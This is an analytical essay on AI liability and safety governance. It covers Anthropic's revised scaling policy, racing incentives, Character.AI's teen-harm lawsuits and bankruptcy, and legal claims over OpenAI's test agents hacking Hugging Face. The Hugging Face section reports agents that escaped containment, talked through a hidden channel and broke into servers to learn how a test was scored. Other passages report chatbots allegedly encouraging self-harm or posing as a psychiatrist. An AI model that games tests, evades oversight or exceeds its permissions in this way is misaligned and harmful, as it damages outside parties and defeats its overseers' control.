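Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, while a pause would have been a credible warning. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and releases the model anyway. They worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency, and they object that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". If collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. They say it could also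 have kept some easier commitments, such as requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

They were still slightly in favour, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Karnofsky accepts part of the blame, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy but let people believe it had bound itself. I find his defence only partly convincing, because in 2023 Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental updates and rejected in advance the excuse that rivals' models were dangerous too.

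OpenAI had allowed for the same argument in its own policy ten months earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition is weak because the minimum it sets depends on the most careless competitor. If several companies adopt such a clause, a single reckless release allows all of them to reduce their safeguards.

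### An invented example with two firms

In this invented example, two firms are about to release competing models, and each can be careful or fast. The table shows what each firm earns.

| Invented example | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 70 |
| Firm A is fast | A earns 70, B earns 30 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

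If B is careful, A earns 70 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, those figures fall to 50 and 30. A therefore earns 20 more by being fast, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms are fast. Each then earns 50, the same as if both had been careful. If each fast release also does 30 of harm to other people and a careful one does none, outsiders lose 60.

A charge above 20 on any fast firm makes care the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a charge of 24, a firm facing a careful rival earns 46 if it is fast and 50 if it is careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 26 if it is fast and 30 if it is careful. Both firms are therefore careful, earn 50 each and never pay the charge. So a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it refuses to adopt alone, because the rule costs it nothing if it also binds the rival, but being careful alone costs it 20.

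Liability can serve as the charge only if the firm expects to pay more than the 20 it gains by being fast, which is two thirds of the harm of 30. If victims prove their case and collect in full six times out of ten, the firm expects to pay 18 and still gains 2. The share it expects to pay falls when victims cannot identify the model, prove fault or reach the company's assets.

A can also change B's incentives by credibly committing to do whatever B does. B then earns 50 whether it is fast or careful, so even a small charge would lead it to choose care. Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals has roughly this form. But A has to be able to see what B is doing, and Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have.

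Karnofsky also denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better if both held back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If B trails and would earn only 40 when both firms are careful, it now gains 30 by being fast against a careful A, so even paying for the whole harm would only make it indifferent between being fast and being careful. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary agreement, but it also suggests that liability alone may not restrain a firm that is behind.

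### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, although speed always wins in the invented example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. The company could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest risk level in its framework. Karnofsky had written in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI's pause came closest to proving him wrong,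 but it was short, and the company began releasing the model on 3 September.

Anthropic's pause also followed an incident. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

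In September, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Two press reports link the pause to earlier incidents. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got round network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects it to events of the summer.

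The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the claim that developers always put speed ahead of safety. OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But the news came only days after the September incident, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost less by waiting than a firm with nothing new to sell would have.

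No law required these pauses, and each company decided for itself when to resume. In the example's terms, an incident works like a charge on speed, because it brings lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. Both leading companies also had incidents in the same summer, so each had less to lose by slowing down. These pauses do not test the harder case covered by Anthropic's 2023 promise, in which a company stops for months, before any accident, while its rivals continue.

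In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked for anonymous ways to report concerns and an end to agreements that stop staff from criticising their employer over risks. The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements rather than an accident, and it is not binding. Anthropic's policy now includes commitments on both requests.

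Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause promise. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This step need not slow either company down. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted any single company could slow down without regulators' help.

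On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a firm that moves fast faces no penalty under it. The audits could still help if rivals learned the findings, because a company can match only the precautions it knows about.

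### How a voluntary promise can matter in court

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards already affect American negligence cases, because courts consider customs and standards when they decide what reasonable care required. A developer that published a sensible policy and followed it can present that to a jury in its defense. If the developer did not follow the policy, a plaintiff can use it to show that the company knew of a danger and had a precaution in mind but did not take it.

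Courts generally do not treat a breach of a company's own rules as proof of negligence. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that a jury may consider such rules but that they do not settle the standard of care. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking a company's rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

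Published promises can also be the basis for a deception claim. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act when a company misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2014 it accused Snapchat of falsely promising that users' messages would disappear for good, and the company settled by accepting twenty years of privacy monitoring. State attorneys general have similar powers, which they are using against OpenAI.

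A policy on catastrophic risk is harder to challenge as deceptive than an advertisement. The government would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom have never read it. A promise about the future is also usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, or kept publicising it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced its change openly on the day it took effect, which probably protects it against most deception claims.

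These rules give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer publishes ten safeguards and carries out eight, while another publishes eight and carries out all of them. Both have taken the same care, but plaintiffs can point to the two safeguards the first developer omitted, and it may have misled its customers. "Ambitious" goals that are explicitly not commitments carry less of this risk. Anthropic's lawyers probably had little reason to object to version 3.0, but the company did not give legal exposure as a reason for the change, and Karnofsky's account points to other motives.

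A developer that weakens its safety promises can still be liable for negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* recalls a 1932 case in which a court found it careless to operate a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Developers could likewise all be careless if they weakened their safeguards together. The argument that rivals' models were just as dangerous may persuade Anthropic's board, but it would be a poor defence against someone whom Anthropic's model had injured. If Anthropic called the danger high in a Risk Report and went ahead anyway, the report could support a claim for punitive damages, which California allows for conscious disregard of other people's safety.

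Companies that document their precautions can also benefit in court. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field that found thorough records of safety management can significantly reduce a company's liability. The benefit is greatest for companies that follow their own documents. Some states have begun to require large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets a minimum for what they must promise. Anthropic addresses those laws in a separate compliance document, so states may not be able to enforce its scaling policy.

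## Character.AI: injury claims against a company that ran out of money

Character.AI, a much smaller company than OpenAI, lets users chat with invented characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but it filed for bankruptcy in October with those settlements still unpaid. The families who sued it cannot expect the company to have the money to pay them, whereas the families suing OpenAI can if they win.

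### Growth and the Google deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. They had led work on a conversational model at Google and left when Google hesitated to release it, according to CzechCrunch's *Dá se přežít, když vás 2x vysají obři?*. Their service opened in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. In spring 2023 they raised $150 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at a valuation above $1 billion.

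Users could talk to a chatbot playing Albert Einstein, a video-game hero or a character they had created, and many talked for hours. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that the company marketed the service as safe for users aged 13 and over, and that large numbers of minors used it. Minors hold about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). The true number may be higher because children can enter a false date of birth.

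Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he had come to believe he was in love with a chatbot that imitated a character from "Game of Thrones". She alleges that Character.AI neither told her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

Six months after his death, Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders and some of their researchers. The two companies had considered a purchase but concluded that regulators would probably not allow it, according to a source in OODAloop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024). OODAloop put the fee at $2 billion and said the money would help buy out early investors. Later reports put the fee at $2.7 billion.

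Investors call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire. The buyer hires the key people and licenses the technology, but the company continues to exist. Microsoft had done the same with the AI developer Inflection that March, for about $650 million, and Amazon with Adept in June, for about $330 million. Character.AI's remaining staff took ownership of the company, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. They stopped developing models and ran the service on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others.

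### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let all but one of the claims go ahead.

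Character.AI argued that its app was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. Dinçer (2025), whose organisation helped to bring the case, described the ruling more broadly in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, writing that the judge had ruled the platform a product.

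American courts had drawn a similar line for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones, and a federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the information in it. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because the company's design choices determine what the chatbot tells the user. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. A character's habit of professing love could be one too, since a developer can train a model to do it or not, but it reaches the user only as words.

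The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive speech, and that holding the company liable would limit what users could hear. They had some support in older cases, such as a 1988 California appeals court decision against parents who blamed their son's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's songs. But a song, unlike a chatbot, is the same for every listener and cannot reply.

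Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. By Dinçer's account, she reasoned that the right to receive speech depends on a speaker who means to express something, and the defendants had not shown that a language model does. The company could have raised the defence again later, with evidence about how its staff shape the characters.

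Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Her ruling does not bind other judges, including the one in California who has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Because the parties settled, no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Plaintiffs can still cite the ruling as an example, and it probably made settlement more attractive to the defendants, who would otherwise have had to hand over internal documents and face a trial.

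### The claims against Google

Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* quotes Garcia's allegation that Character.AI had become "the vehicle for the dangerous and untested technology" that Google would eventually control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google never had a role in designing or managing its model. Google also pointed out that Sewell had died before the licence deal.

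Garcia argued both that Google took on Character.AI's liabilities through the deal and that Google had helped to create the product, which would make it responsible for its own earlier conduct. The date would be a good defence only against the first argument. Conway let the claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing continue, finding only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to hold Google responsible. Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026) overstates this as a finding that there was enough to hold Google responsible.

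### Settlements and state lawsuits

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had agreed to settle. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

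Kentucky sued the next day, alleging that the product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation" (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026). Pennsylvania followed in May, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. By October, 46 states and territories were investigating. New York's attorney general reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 (Ryan, 2026, *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*).

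Character.AI disputed the states' account of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters and limits on minors. It had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations in late 2025, three years after the service opened and a year after Garcia sued. The lawsuits probably pushed the company to act, but nothing had required it to restrict minors before any of them came to harm.

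### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, Mint reported. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

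Before the filing, Disney had arranged to hire most of Character.AI's staff and license its technology. In September 2025 it had ordered the company to stop using Disney characters. A year later it hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the chief executive, and it expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It also agreed to pay the company $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to its code and patents, without the website or the users' data. Infobae reports that Disney had paid $7.5 million of this by 18 September, including a $2 million refundable deposit.

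Disney insisted on completing the licence deal through a bankruptcy court, according to court filings cited in Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. A bankruptcy judge can approve a sale "free and clear", which gives creditors a claim on the sale money but prevents them from pursuing the buyer. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges applied this broadly in 2003, when it held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. Under Disney's draft order, the deal is not a merger and Character.AI remains responsible for its own obligations.

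State attorneys general asked the judge, Brendan Shannon, to stop the licence sale. According to *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026), they argued that Disney had secured the deal before the case began and that its hiring had put off other bidders. Shannon let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, which he may consider separately.

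The app went to a different bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which was formed only in November and opened with an offer of $10 million. Its money comes from the venture fund Octave, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). It won with $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million counting other benefits to Character.AI, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. After 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' private conversations, the buyer agreed not to take the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

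Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 December. On 3 December the states and a court-appointed privacy examiner asked him to delay the hearing by seven days (Geoghegan 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Neither sale was final at that point.

### Where the families stand among the creditors

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. An injured person files a claim in the bankruptcy instead. If the parties cannot agree on what a death or injury claim is worth, a federal trial court decides. States can continue lawsuits that enforce their consumer-protection laws, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

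The law then sets the order of payment. Lenders with security over particular assets come first, up to the value of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' fees and bills the company has run up since filing, followed by certain unpaid wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors, including the families and any supplier with an unpaid bill, share what remains in proportion to their claims. State claims for consumers' losses generally rank with this group too, while penalties may rank lower, and shareholders come last.

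Settling did not improve the families' position. In October, Character.AI still described its agreements with the five families as preliminary. According to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, Reuters found from court documents that the company had neither completed the agreements nor paid the families. An unpaid settlement is an ordinary debt, so the families may receive only a fraction of the sums they agreed to.

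Suppose, using invented figures, that the sales raise $45 million, and that secured lenders and the costs of the case take $15 million. If ordinary creditors prove claims of $60 million, and the families and states prove another $90 million, the remaining $30 million has to cover $150 million in claims. Each of these creditors gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim receives $1 million. Liability insurance could add to this if Character.AI has a policy that covers such claims.

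Google may be a much better source of money for the families. It is a party to the settlements and can afford to pay them, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of the money it promised. The halt on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, and in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release other parties from victims' claims without the victims' consent. If the Florida settlement collapsed, Garcia could try to revive her case against Google. She might still not recover her full damages from Google, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

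### Whether the lawsuits caused the failure

Character.AI would have lost money even without the lawsuits. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026). Revenue grew during the year but was still only about $5.3 million in August. At that rate of spending, the company would have fallen about $4.2 million short that month before legal costs.

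The company's founders had also left, and long conversations were expensive to run. It introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026, cut staff and switched some conversations to simpler models, but it kept losing money.

But a startup can survive for years on losses if investors keep funding them, and the lawsuits probably made it harder for Character.AI to raise that money. In summer 2025 its executives were discussing selling the company or raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, but they found neither a buyer nor an investor. According to court documents described in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), the lawsuits and regulatory risks had put off potential bidders.

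Under deterrence theory, this would be a partial success, since investors were taking the risk of harm into account. But they did so only after children had died, and by then the company's early backers had sold their stakes.

### Who kept the gains

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024, about 60 times the $44.7 million in cash that the two sales would bring in. Even the highest estimate of the company's liabilities, $100 million, is less than 4% of that. If the company had kept 2% of Google's fee in reserve, it would have had $54 million for claimants, more than the cash from both sales. The law did not require it to keep anything. Much of the fee went to early investors, and limited liability generally protects shareholders who have taken their money out.

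This is the judgment-proof problem from the first section, except that Character.AI once had the money. The 2024 deal has the same effect on claimants whatever the motive, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the parties designed it to escape injury claims. They were worried about competition regulators, and Garcia did not sue until two months after the deal.

The licence gave Google the technology and the researchers without the company's liabilities, including any for Sewell's death. Google would be liable only if a court found that it had itself contributed to the harm. If it had bought the company through a merger, it would have taken on those liabilities, and so would have had a financial reason to ask how the service treated teenagers before agreeing on a price.

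Courts can sometimes hold a buyer of assets liable for the seller's wrongs, for instance when the deal is effectively a merger. Under *Ray v. Alad* (1977), California courts can also hold a buyer strictly liable if it takes over a manufacturer's business and continues the same product line. These exceptions fit Google poorly because Character.AI kept running its own app for two more years. According to Infobae, John Newman, a law professor and former Federal Trade Commission official, has said that the Disney deal also has a form such protections were not meant for.

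Creditors can ask a court to reverse payments that left a company with too little money to meet its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers only payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing, which would exclude those made in August 2024, though state laws often allow four years. The creditors would have to show that the August 2024 payout left Character.AI with unreasonably little capital, which is difficult because the company survived another two years.

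Disney expects to pay the staff $180 million, nine times what it pays for the licence, and none of the staff money goes to the creditors. This can reasonably be defended, because employees are free to leave, California courts rarely enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and a company that was running out of cash might have lost them anyway. In that case the creditors could have ended up with less than $44.7 million. If the contested releases cover the company's own claims against Disney, the creditors could lose the chance to argue that Disney paid too little.

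Character.AI was no longer a frontier developer when it failed, because it had stopped training its own models after its 2024 deal with Google. So its bankruptcy is better evidence about small companies that build products on other people's models than about OpenAI or Anthropic, which could pay claims of this size many times over. But Google is a frontier developer, and it now employs the founders and holds a licence to the technology, while Character.AI kept the app and most of its legal risk.

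## The Hugging Face break-in: harm to a company that was not a customer

The teenagers in the Character.AI cases had opened the app themselves, but Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was harmed in July 2026 by a system it had not chosen to use. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, when hundreds of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own, and it can afford to pay for the damage. Hugging Face still decided not to sue, and the lawsuits over the break-in have come from nonprofits and the state of California.

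### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. *The Hugging Face Breach*, a note by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, identifies two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Their task was to score as high as possible on the test, and they went to Hugging Face for material that would help.

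A commentator in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared the break-in to a pupil breaking into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated afterwards, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

*OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack lasted more than two days, according to the California attorney general (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). Hugging Face reported that the intruders reached a limited number of internal data sets and some service credentials. A later lawsuit claims that they also gained access to parts of the systems that run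 the company's service (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell from them whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Hugging Face therefore bore the cost of the investigation as well as the repairs, and neither company has published a figure. If OpenAI had not noticed or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to ask for compensation.

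### The legal routes open to Hugging Face

Hugging Face could claim negligence, but in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, an opinion piece from the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Weil thought fault would be hard to prove. Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards, but testing a less restricted model has benefits, and OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had tried to isolate them.

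The negligence claim has looked stronger since then. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the nonprofit plaintiff's chronology, which is drawn largely from OpenAI's and METR's reports. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. On these facts, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have kept the tests stopped until it understood the earlier failure, without having to attack the decision to test without safeguards. Much would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew on 5 July.

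Causation would be easy to prove because OpenAI has documented it, but the type of loss is a bigger obstacle. California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that staff hours spent on an investigation are the same kind of loss. Hugging Face could reasonably respond that tampering with its servers and data was property damage, but a court might not agree.

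The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. But it covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, which Weil reads as referring to human beings. So far there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The act also excludes civil claims over negligently designed software, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI for building its models carelessly. Hugging Face would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's staff had watched the agents inside its servers and let them continue.

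Vicarious liability would have been the simplest route if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. Weil points out that OpenAI would then be liable however carefully it had hired and trained him. But an AI agent has no legal fault to pass on to the company. If legislatures changed this, courts would have to ask whether the agent was doing its assigned job. Weil compares this to a nightclub, which is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door but not when he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing the test score OpenAI had asked for, so OpenAI would probably be liable under such a rule.

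Product liability does not require the victim to be a customer. California's Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that people in another car could sue the maker of a defective car. But the maker must have put the product on the market, and OpenAI had not released the more capable of the two models in the test. It was already selling the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the agents in the test ran with weaker safeguards than the version customers could buy. Hugging Face would also have to argue that software is a product, which is disputed.

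A developer may therefore face stricter liability for a model it sells than for a less restricted version it runs privately. Weil notes that most existing and proposed AI rules leave the same gap, because they apply only once a company releases a model. If LASST's chronology is right, a rule requiring developers to report any escape from a test, and to keep the test stopped until an outsider had checked the repair, might have prevented the July break-in.

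Hugging Face's best claim is probably under California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. This is a lower standard than the federal law's, because a company can know that something is happening without intending it. The computer's owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking what the intruder altered, and the court may also award legal fees. Hugging Face would still have to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew enough about what the agents were doing.

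### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNN on 31 July that he did not want to sue OpenAI. He said that AI needed more collaboration and that a startup of about 200 people lacked the legal resources, or the will, to spend its time on lawsuits (Novak (2026), *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). In the same interview he called the attack a crime. He wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences, and to publish complete records of what the models had done (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). It was unclear at the time whether OpenAI would agree, and Delangue had weakened his bargaining position by saying publicly that he did not want to sue.

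A shortage of money cannot fully explain why Hugging Face has not sued. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). A company worth that much can afford a lawsuit. Hugging Face also had a relationship with OpenAI to protect, since OpenAI publishes some of its models there and Delangue described it as a good partner before the break-in. Nvidia has even more to protect, because it sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it. The time limits for suing are two years under the federal law and three under California's, so the new owner could still sue, but it has little reason to.

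Suppose, with invented figures, that the clean-up cost Hugging Face $3 million, that a lawsuit would cost $2 million, and that the chance of winning is 60%. If each side pays its own lawyers, Hugging Face expects to recover $1.8 million, less than the lawsuit costs, so it does not sue. If the court makes OpenAI pay the legal costs of a successful claim, the expected recovery rises to 60% of $5 million, or $3 million, which is $1 million more than the lawsuit costs. But if suing would also cost Hugging Face more than $1 million in lost business with OpenAI, it still does not sue, and OpenAI pays nothing for the $3 million of harm.

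A victim compares the cost of suing with what she can win, and has no reason to count the accidents that her lawsuit might prevent by making other companies more careful (Shavell, *The Fundamental Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System*, 1997). The companies most exposed to AI agents are often software businesses that buy from frontier developers, sell to them or hope to. Their claims are the least likely to reach a court, and strict liability would not change that, although it would improve their chances of winning.

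### LASST's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he decided somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not and Nvidia announced the purchase, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST does not believe that agents have ever broken into its own systems.

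Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue for damages under California's anti-hacking law. LASST therefore sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another law or is unfair. It alleges that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law by causing the unauthorised access, taking or using data, and introducing malicious code. LASST argues that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew too or were wilfully blind (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Some agents had written in their reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The law normally treats what an employee knows on the job as known to the employer, but a court would have to extend that rule to software, which raises the same difficulty as vicarious liability.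 The wilful blindness argument is more conventional and depends on internal documents.

The unfairness claim is closer to an economic argument. LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The complaint has some merit, because a developer that tests attack agents without adequate containment leaves every other company to pay for stronger defences. But the letter's advice was also sensible, since criminals will use AI for attacks whatever OpenAI does in its tests.

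LASST first has to show that it can sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court counted the staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss, provided the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the incident caused it no additional loss.

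LASST also relies on a California statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's similar suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

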